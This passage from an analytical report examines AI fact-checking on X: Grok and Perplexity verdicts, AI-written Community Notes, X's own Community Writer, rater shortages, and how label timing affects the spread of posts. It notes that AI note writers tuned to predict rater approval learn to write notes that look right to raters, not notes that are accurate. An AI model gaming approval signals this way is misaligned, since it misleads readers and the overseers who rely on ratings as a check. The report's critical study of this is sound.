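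DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. Macro F1 rose by an average of 233%, to as much as 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching summary and copying its rating.

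DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the information they gave the models included the verdicts. A fairer test would have given the models only the evidence. The 0.90 result is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that even older models can recognise a finished fact-check and apply it when the claim is repeated.

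### Grok and Perplexity on X

People on X ask about whole posts, often with slang, pictures or several claims, whereas laboratory tests use tidy claims. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made between February and September 2025 by tagging Grok or Perplexity, an AI search assistant, in a thread. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate.

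On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either bot agreed with them. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API, the programmers' interface, agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. However, a sample of 100 posts could easily miss a real difference of several points. The result still suggests that a public bot's accuracy depends on how the platform sets it up as well as on the underlying model.

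A September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, has 1,555,275 requests and a larger sample of 188 rated posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings in that sample, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. The gap has shrunk from almost ten points to less than two, partly because the fact-checkers agreed less on the new sample. By this measure, replacing one hired fact-checker with Grok-3 would have barely changed how often two ratings matched.

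The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false. Wack and Warren found closer agreement when they had a Perplexity model judge several hundred posts on which Grok had given a plain answer. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Leaving out Grok's mixed answers makes agreement more likely, so the higher figures aren't clear evidence that the bots improved.

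Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from a language model made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, but not to Perplexity. A platform that gives its assistant a strong public identity may therefore lose some of the benefit.

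### Causes of wrong verdicts

Claims about breaking events are hard to check because the pages that would settle them don't exist yet. Xu and colleagues built a test around 737 news events from November 2025, with 4,392 claims that an AI model wrote and people then reviewed. Each model judged the claims using evidence available three days before the event, on the day itself, and three days after it. With the earliest evidence, the right answer for 84% of the claims was "ambiguous". GPT-5.2 was right 80.7% of the time, but Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was right only 23.7% of the time because it kept calling claims real or fake. Even with evidence from three days after the event, the best of the 18 models was right only 82% of the time.

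An early verdict can also become outdated. Lu and Setiawan give the example of Facebook, which removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory and allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea had begun to attract serious attention. An automated reply stays in the thread after the evidence changes, unless the platform finds and updates it.

Pictures and videos add to the difficulty. A search for the words of a caption may confirm that an attack took place, even though the video under it shows a different war or no real event. Detecting this requires tools such as reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes AI-generated footage of strikes circulating alongside recycled war images. Only about 5% of the answered questions in Wack and Warren's data were about whether a picture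 or video was authentic, so this weakness may barely affect overall accuracy but still do serious damage during a war.

Much less is known about accuracy in languages other than English. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that most of the prompts were not in English. Renault and colleagues' dataset contains only English requests, and AVeriTeC and LiveFact are also in English. Bobek and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which models' fact-checking performance varied by language. Results are likely to be worse wherever few professionals publish fact-checks, because a search will find fewer existing verdicts.

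A model with good average accuracy can still repeat the same error many times. Ten professionals checking similar posts will probably make different mistakes, but one model answering ten thousand questions about the same rumour may make the same mistake in most of its answers. Asking the model again is a poor safeguard. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs on each claim in Ghafoor and colleagues' set of 84 false claims, yet it rejected fewer than half of them. A second model from another company is a better check, but it may read the same misleading pages.

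### Guessing and abstaining

A model that abstains when its confidence is low can give fewer wrong verdicts without becoming any better at checking claims. Suppose it gives verdicts on 1,000 claims and gets 75% right, so 250 are wrong. If it abstained on the 400 hardest claims, where it is right only 55% of the time, it would avoid 180 of those errors. The other 600 verdicts would include 70 errors, and accuracy would rise to 88%. This works only if the model's confidence predicts its mistakes well.

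Wack and Warren found that Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered about and gave a mixed answer on 20.0%. It named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers and referred vaguely to reports or searches in another 59.8%. The rest offered no evidence. Readers therefore usually couldn't tell a well-supported verdict from a guess.

One reason for guessing is that models draw on what they remember from training even when told to use the evidence provided. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge a claim, removed the sentences it had cited, and asked again. Models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence, when a model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information". In one example, an 8-billion-parameter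 Llama model still supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, even though the sentence that established this had been removed. The verdict was still correct because the claim is true, but a model that relies on memory to judge a new rumour about a familiar politician could give a confident verdict based on outdated knowledge.

Lu and Setiawan found further signs of memorised answers. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%, though some drop is to be expected because a claim without names is harder to judge by any method. Overall accuracy barely reflected this loss, falling only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model called nearly everything false and most of the claims were false.

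Developers can reduce guessing by training or instructing a model to be more cautious, but the model may then also leave some answerable questions unanswered. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5.1 at recognising that the earliest evidence was too thin (80.7% against 68.4%), but it did slightly worse once three days of coverage were available (77.3% against 80.8%).

### The case for automated verdicts

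The first argument for automated verdicts is coverage. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, usually within a minute of being asked. It also confirmed true posts, which Community Notes can't do publicly. It agrees with professional fact-checkers about as much as they agree with one another, and people who read such checks form more accurate beliefs.

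Language models can give excellent results under favourable conditions. *SciTrue* (2026) combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and scored 96.2% on pairs of scientific claims in a development test. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used an automated procedure that extracts claims from a chatbot's messages and scores each one after a web search. In a validation by the procedure's developers, its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The ratings of the professionals in Allen and colleagues' study had an average correlation of only 0.62 with one another, although they were rating news articles, which are harder to reduce to separate claims.

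This case is convincing when a reader asks about an ordinary, well-documented claim. It is much weaker for labelling posts that nobody has asked about, because so few of them are false. If Gemini 3.8 Flash were right 79% of the time on both true and false claims, it would do no better than the lay panel in the earlier example, whose precision on an open feed was only 4%. Even in a queue where half the posts are false, more than 40% of the "false" labels from a small model that calls two-thirds of true claims false would be wrong. Search and better instructions would improve these figures, but none of the 2026 tests comes near the false-alarm rate of about 0.1% that labelling an open feed requires.

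A model's agreement with human checkers is also a weaker argument for relying on its verdicts than it first appears. A majority vote among three professionals cancels some of their individual errors, but three answers from one model offer little of that protection. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that fact-checks from language models significantly changed people's trust in news even when the checks were wrong or inconclusive. An earlier experiment by DeVerna and colleagues found that AI fact-checks could make people worse at judging headlines.

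The ratio of thirty answers per displayed note also overstates how many readers benefit. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach small audiences, often hardly anyone but the person who asked, whereas a displayed note appears under the post for everyone. Automated answers may also discourage people from writing notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected participation in Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that projection. Other changes on X during those months could account for part of the shortfall.

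## AI-written notes approved by human raters

An AI note writer can search for and weigh evidence as Grok does when answering a user's question, but human raters decide whether the public sees the note. X announced AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one on 2 September.

### From a flagged post to a proposed note

Anyone can build an AI note writer and connect it to X through an API. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), whose team at X runs the system, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Human contributors can write notes on any post, but AI writers must choose from feeds of posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or less directly, for example by asking Grok whether the post is true. The smallest feed, the only one open to new AI writers, has about 430 posts a day, each doubted by several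 people. The largest has about 24,000 a day and requires only one sign of doubt per post.

A new AI writer has to pass a test on 50 trial notes before its notes go to raters. At least 95% of the trial notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. Enough of them must also address the post's claim without adding opinion, according to a model trained on past ratings. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this test, 32 had gone on to publish a note, and 19 were still active.

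X then limits how many notes each writer can submit a day based on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes rated "Helpful" minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by the total number of its recent notes. If raters approve 14 of a writer's last 100 notes and reject 4, its hit rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. A writer with a 20% hit rate can submit 500.

The busiest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X itself runs from several accounts. It works in four stages:

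1. A prediction model picks the posts most likely to end up with a displayed note. It discards 83% of the largest feed.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X. Each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources.
4. After submission, another model looks at the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

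In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes on about 240,000 posts, counting second attempts and revisions. It submitted notes on about 40,000 of them, and X displayed about 3,600. Human raters make the final decision, but software discarded five out of six drafts before any rater could see them.

### Collaborative notes

In February 2026 X began having Grok draft a note when a contributor with "top writer" status requests one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Grok replaces the draft with a new version if the system judges it to be a meaningful improvement.

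*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts. Feedback improved the notes, with final versions scoring significantly higher for helpfulness than first drafts. Notes with seven or more versions improved most. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

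Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "Helpful" status. Even if each was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts had one displayed. The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, but the median collaborative note had five, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Revisions also lose raters, since only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. The posts may also be harder, as no one had proposed any other note on 76.5% of them. Even a low success rate on those posts adds some coverage.

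### AI and human notes on the same posts

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and then wrote it. GPT-5-mini skipped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters submitted 108,169 ratings across the two sets.

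Li and Bakker first modelled each rating on X's scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). They allowed the AI notes' advantage to vary with the rater's factor *f*, the position on X's scale of viewpoints. Here negative values are left-leaning and positive values right-leaning. Their estimates give

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*².

For a centrist rater (*f* = 0), the AI notes' advantage is 0.104, on top of an average of 0.785 for human notes. It is almost as large for a left-leaning rater at −0.5 (0.100), but only 0.013 for a right-leaning rater at +0.5. Raters beyond about +0.55 on the right or −1.0 on the left prefer the human notes. A note needs support from both sides to be displayed, and the AI notes gained little on the right.

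The advantage is also small when the same rater judges both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes tied in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note won 15.8%, and the human note won 13.2%.

To compare scores fairly, Li and Bakker then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's scoring model on those alone. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Each note had only about eight ratings, so only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes would have appeared, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

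### Conflicting shown rates

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, found a much larger AI advantage in the 423,915 notes that people and 24 active AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. But X displayed Li and Bakker's AI notes less often than the human notes on the same posts.

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
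| De and colleagues, notes from February to May 2026, without collaborative ones | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer and people on the same posts | 13.07% | 18.02% |

The results conflict mainly because the studies compare AI notes with very different sets of human notes. R Street counted every note by a person, including those on obscure posts that few raters see. In 17.6% of all these human notes, the writer had classified the post as not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Excluding those notes would put the human shown rate at about 11%. AI writers receive posts that users have already doubted. On the posts Li and Bakker's AI writer selected, human notes had a shown rate of 18.02%, twice the rate for human notes in general. Much of the AI advantage in R Street's data probably comes from the choice of posts rather than the writing.

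Timing explains why Li and Bakker's AI notes did worse than the human notes on those posts. Their AI writer had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. X's model lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so this difference can decide whether a note appears. For example, a note that would score 0.52 with unlimited ratings scores 0.44 with 51 ratings, which is above the 0.40 threshold for appearing, but only 0.37 with 22 ratings. Li and Bakker found no sign that AI notes received fewer ratings when they went up at about the same time as human notes.

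The best comparison of the notes themselves comes from people who rated every note on a post, and they slightly favoured the AI writer's notes. That result covers only one AI writer, built on a small, cheap model. Approval rates vary widely among other AI writers. In R Street's data, among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved fewer than half of those from two of the AI accounts but more than 86% of those from each of the seven busiest.

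### Helpful ratings and accuracy

Raters don't have to check a note's facts, and the reasons they gave for their ratings suggest that AI notes benefit more from their style and sources than from greater accuracy. In Li and Bakker's data, on posts with both AI and human notes, raters credited AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But when raters had objections, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% against 22.6%, not a significant difference).

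Raters objected that no note was needed much more often for AI notes than for human ones. R Street describes two AI notes that were accurate but useless. One identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only making a joke. The other pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. One developer improved his AI note writer by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

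Other AI notes have been plainly false. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle misdated an MSNBC clip of a large crowd at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. Its note claimed that the clip was from 2017, but it was from October 2025, the same month as the note. Another AI note said that an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and a third called him a private citizen. A model that relies on outdated training data can easily make such mistakes.

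Raters approved none of the three notes, which is evidence that the human check works against obvious errors. But contributors can see every proposed note, so a false claim can spread even from a rejected one. Someone took a screenshot of the proposed note about the Boston video, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

Raters are less likely to catch a subtle mistake, such as a real statistic for the wrong year. X also uses raters' past judgments to train one of its two Grok models, which learned from notes that people had found helpful, and the models that reject drafts do so by predicting whether raters will approve them. This should make notes clearer and better sourced, but it also trains the system to write notes that look right to raters. The more closely an AI writer is fitted to ratings, the less its good ratings indicate that its notes are accurate. The study that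 found 97% of vaccine notes accurate predates AI writers, so it doesn't show how accurate their notes are.

### X as the main author

In November 2025, CJR found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. At the time, Indicator believed that hobbyists and researchers ran the accounts.

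Most of those notes came from X. In October the researcher Renée DiResta reported with Indicator that six accounts run by X had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all displayed notes (DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*). X's own engineers, Miller and colleagues, similarly put the Community Writer's share at 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June. X has also published the writer's code with a list of the accounts it has used.

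Twitter started the programme so that the company would no longer decide what counted as misleading. DiResta argues that X has now taken back much of that power. Raters can still block any note X writes, but they can only choose among proposed notes. If Grok gets a subject wrong, the same mistake can appear in proposed notes on many posts.

Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same test and quotas as any other AI writer. But an outsider has to pay to use Grok or X's posts, which are among the most common sources in notes, while X's engineers can use both for free. An outsider would also struggle to afford 240,000 drafts in a month. The Community Writer uses live rating data to delete failing notes, and these data are open only to writers with at least 100 more helpful than unhelpful notes in the past 90 days. X's notes are not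 obviously better than those of its rivals. About 9% reach "Helpful" status, counting the ones it deleted, and DiResta describes this rate as similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people.

AI writers have clearly increased the number of notes that readers see. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. Miller and colleagues call this an addition to human work and point out that humans had proposed no note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note. But contributors may have left those posts alone because an AI note was already there. An 86% rise means 186 displayed notes for every 100 before AI writers joined. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the 186, everyone else wrote about 84, roughly a sixth fewer than before. The AI notes were therefore not all additional, although human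 writers may have left for other reasons, including Grok's replies.

The disclosure also weakens part of R Street's policy case. The institute opposes European-style regulation of content moderation in the United States, wants federal law to override state rules on AI used for fact-checking, and supports keeping Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. It argued that state rules would hurt small operators, often individuals, who it believed ran the most productive AI writers. By June 2026, however, the most productive writer belonged to one of the companies best able to afford compliance staff. The disclosure doesn't affect the institute's other arguments, such as its concern about official pressure on speech, but those depend more on its view of government than on the data about notes.

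### Rater attention

AI can write as many notes as its operators will pay for, but volunteers still rate them. DiResta reports that 88% of notes remain at "Needs More Ratings", a share that has barely changed in three years. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with that status had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte argues that the main bottleneck is now choosing notes rather than writing them.

The number of ratings per displayed note is therefore a useful measure of how much rater effort a writer uses. R Street calculated 304 for AI notes and 908 for human notes. About two-thirds of this gap, on a proportional scale, comes from the AI notes' higher shown rate. The rest comes from AI notes attracting fewer ratings, an average of 55 compared with 81 for human notes. Factors other than quality also contribute to both differences. The shown rate depends heavily on the choice of post, as the comparison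 on matched posts showed. Notes on popular posts also keep collecting ratings after they are displayed, so a high count isn't all wasted effort.

X's own writer needs even fewer ratings per displayed note. In June it produced 52% of displayed notes with 22% of all ratings, nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as everyone else combined. It saves ratings by avoiding posts that few people will see and by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. But a note can get poor early ratings because it is wrong or because it corrects a claim that one side wants to believe, and predicting approval doesn't require a model to distinguish these cases.

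R Street estimates that fully rating 7,040 neglected AI notes would put another 6,193 on display and raise the share of AI notes shown to 37.7%. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that raters would approve neglected notes as often as the AI notes that already have a verdict, 88.8% of which were approved. Contributors can skip notes that don't impress them, so the neglected ones are likely to be worse on average. The institute's estimate that AI notes replaced between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional work is also generous. The lower figure prices all 31,464 AI notes at 20 minutes of professional work each, including the four in five that readers never saw.

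R Street suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records, and adding AI raters whose ratings would count less than human ones. X already gives top writers priority when it alerts raters. Going further would favour X's own accounts, which qualify as top writers. AI raters would relieve the shortage of raters more directly, but they would replace some of the human judgment that distinguishes these notes from automated verdicts. If AI raters were trained on the same past ratings as the AI writers, they would tend to approve those writers' mistakes.

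### An AI writer for election rumours

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an AI writer that DiResta built for the November 2026 midterm elections (DiResta, 2026). The AI writer looks for note requests about American elections, searches for evidence, and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's output. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

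The first difficulty was getting the evidence. State and local government websites list polling-place closing times and voter identification rules, but they often block automated visitors. Election officials may also explain an incident on Facebook or X, where an AI note writer can't necessarily retrieve the post. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. A better language model wouldn't solve this, but election offices could by letting such programs read their pages. Even then, someone has to find out what happened before posting it online, and on election day local officials are busy running the election.

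The other difficulty is that raters can reject a correct note. Before building her program, DiResta followed a rumour that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The rumour began when an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated the vote totals, and Elon Musk helped spread it. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none won enough support from both sides to appear.

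AI writers do better than people on political subjects overall. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI-written political notes and 5.7% of human-written ones, although the choice of posts probably explains part of that difference too. Neutral wording and good sources probably help, but less so when one side rejects the correction. X's software also holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, and more ratings from the same side won't release them. For a rumour like the one about Pratt, a faster or more prolific writer mostly adds accurate notes that only contributors can see.

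## How quickly a label must appear

Even when raters on both sides approve a note, it usually appears late. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have historically become visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened. How much a label can limit a post's spread therefore depends on both how quickly the label appears and how quickly attention to the post fades.

### How attention fades

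In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly for 11 hours and again after 24 hours. The median tweet received half of its 24-hour views within 79.5 minutes. In a larger sample, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting, on average. These were ordinary tweets, though, and the median one had only seven views after half an hour.

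Posts that attract notes stay active for longer than other posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) tracked reposts of 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had written notes. Posts that later displayed a note took an average of 6.25 hours to reach half of the reposts they received in the first 36 hours. That gives a platform several hours to act on a viral post.

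Suppose a post uses up half of its remaining views every 5 hours. After 15 hours, or three halvings, 12.5% of the views are still to come. If a label appears then and halves sharing from that point on, it prevents about 6% of all the sharing the post would have had. The same label at 1 hour reaches the last 87% of views and prevents about 44%. In general, if *h* is the time in which half the remaining views are used up, *t* the label's delay and *e* the share of later sharing it stops,

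sharing prevented = *e* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Label appears after | Views still to come (*h* = 5 hours) | Sharing prevented (*h* = 5 hours) | Sharing prevented (*h* = 80 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 44% | 30% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 15 hours | 12.5% | 6% | Almost none |
| 24 hours | 4% | 2% | Almost none |

Posts keep getting views for longer than this formula's repeated halving implies. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, the rate of new views fell roughly in proportion to one over the post's age. Late labels should therefore do a little better than the table suggests, especially on posts that reach a new audience days later.

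### Measured delays

Reported delays for Community Notes range from about six hours to two weeks. R Street measured the time from when a note was written to its first rating outcome. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), measured the delay from when the post was published. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) timed the writing and rating stages separately for posts about health. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports an average from the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA).

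| What the clock measures | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User's question to Grok's reply | Median 59 seconds | Wack and Warren |
| Note written to rating outcome | Median 6.0 hours (AI notes) and 6.3 hours (human notes), mean 21 to 22 hours | R Street |
| Health post to first note written | Median 10.4 hours | *Beyond the Crowd* |
| Rating stage for notes on health posts | Median 7.2 hours | *Beyond the Crowd* |
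| Post to displayed note, March 2024 to March 2025 | Median 15.6 hours | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Post to displayed note, October 2022 to June 2024 | Median 18.1 hours, mean 61.4 hours | Chuai and colleagues |
| Time for a note to go live, 2025 | Mean 14 days | Chopra, reporting DDIA |
| Professional check | Hours to days, sometimes weeks | R Street |

R Street's 6 hours and ISD's 15.6 hours are compatible, because ISD's figure includes the time before anyone writes a note. For the health posts, the median wait for a note was 10.4 hours and the median rating time was 7.2 hours. Medians don't strictly add up, but these total 17.6 hours, close to both figures for the whole process.

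DDIA's 14 days is an average, which a few very late notes can dominate, so a median is a better guide to what happens to a typical noted post. A note's status locks after two weeks, so the wait for ratings could average 14 days only if nearly every note appeared at the deadline. DDIA almost certainly measured from when the post was published, and some of the posts must be very old. For example, if 99 notes appear after 16 hours and one appears on a post from 1,330 days ago, the median delay is 16 hours and the mean is 14 days. The choice of which old posts to include can therefore change the mean several times over. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of 65.7 hours for notes from January 2023 to May 2025, less than a fifth of DDIA's figure.

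These delays all exclude notes that never reach an outcome, so a shortage of raters can worsen without lengthening the median. R Street's monthly median delay fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 between September 2025 and early 2026. But *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors submitted 59% more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so total ratings grew by only about 3%. The notes that succeed may be appearing sooner while more of the others wait indefinitely.

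Notes have done worse in emergencies. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only five displayed a note, after a median of 46 hours. Five posts are too few for a reliable median, and the lack of notes on the other 45 is a larger problem than the delay.

Grok's 59 seconds are counted from when a user asks, so someone who asks about a ten-hour-old post gets an answer about ten hours after it went up. Grok still usually answers before a note appears. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that displayed a note, only 55 did so before the first question to Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. Where contributors wrote a note at all, the median one was written half an hour after the question, so writing was not the main cause of the delay on these posts. Ordinary replies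 can also be quicker than notes, as the title of *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) indicates, but they reach far fewer people than a label on the post.

Professional checks are harder to time because each covers a claim, which may appear in many posts, and it isn't obvious which post to measure the delay from. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) identifies speed as one of the main limits on checks of election rumours. The finding that claims had received 35% of their attention before the first check isn't comparable with the 80% figure for notes, because a claim can keep spreading in new posts after each individual post has faded. A check that takes three days is too late for the original post, but claim matching can attach it to new copies within minutes.

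### Effects on spread

The best evidence on notes and sharing comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023, of which 6,757 displayed one. For each post that displayed a note, they built a synthetic control, a blend of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match the real post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the note.

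In the 48 hours after display, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Measured against each post's total since publication, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The effect depended heavily on speed:

| Note displayed after | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
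| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Each row covers a quarter of the noted posts. The fastest quarter accounts for nearly two-thirds of the reposts prevented. Some of that may reflect the kinds of posts that get quick notes, because Slaughter and colleagues could not vary the delay themselves. The whole design could also be biased if posts whose notes fail differ from those whose notes succeed, for example by being less clearly false. This is less worrying because the results held when the researchers built the controls only from posts whose notes had scored highly.

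Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues reached similar results with a different method. They paired each post that displayed a note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in each after the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0%, but total reposts over 36 hours by only 15.3%. In both studies, the reduction in total reposts is about a quarter of the reduction in later reposts, which implies that roughly three-quarters of reposts had happened before the note appeared. They also estimated that showing every note two hours after posting would have cut total reposts by 53.1%. The formula above gives about 50% for a half-life of 6.25 hours and a 62% reduction, so it works reasonably well for early labels.

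An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no clear effect. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared 30,267 posts from before and after X made notes public. The data included each post's final count of retweets and likes, but not when these arrived. After the American launch, retweets of posts with helpful notes fell by 35.5% relative to posts whose critical notes had not been approved, but retweets of posts that contributors had called accurate, which never display notes, fell by 39.5% relative to the same group. The researchers concluded that wider changes on the platform had probably caused both declines. Relative to the posts called accurate, the notes had no significant effect.

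This result is compatible with the later studies. Most of the sharing in the final counts happened before a note could affect it, as notes then took more than two days to appear on average. The estimate was also imprecise: the published coefficient for retweets after the American launch corresponds to a 17% reduction, with a 95% interval from a 41% reduction to a 17% increase. An overall reduction of 12% or 15% is well within that range. Delay may not be the full explanation, since the study also found no effect among posts whose notes appeared within about 14 hours, but that group was even smaller.

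### Speed against evidence

A faster label is usually based on less evidence, and the safeguards that make notes reliable, such as waiting for raters from both sides, take time.

Suppose a platform reviews 50 false posts and 50 true ones, each of which would get 1,000 shares without a label. At 1 hour, it would label 75% of the false posts but also 25% of the true ones. By 15 hours, better evidence would let it label 95% of the false posts and only 5% of the true ones.

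| | Label at 1 hour | Label at 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of false posts prevented | 16,300 | 3,000 |
| Shares of true posts prevented | 5,400 | 160 |

The early label prevents about 13,300 more false shares, but also about 5,300 more true ones. Since that is 2.5 false shares for every true one, the early label is the better choice only if losing a true share does less than 2.5 times the harm of a false one. That may hold for celebrity gossip, but not for a real evacuation order. The calculation also leaves out people who believe the wrong label, so it overstates the benefit of labeling early.

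Removing idle time avoids this trade-off. In the worked example, a label that appeared after the full 17.6 hours for the health posts would prevent 4% of sharing. If a note were ready as soon as the post appeared, only the 7.2 hours of rating would remain, and the label would prevent 18%. Removing the rating stage instead would prevent only 12%, and would also remove the human check.

### Options before and after a verdict

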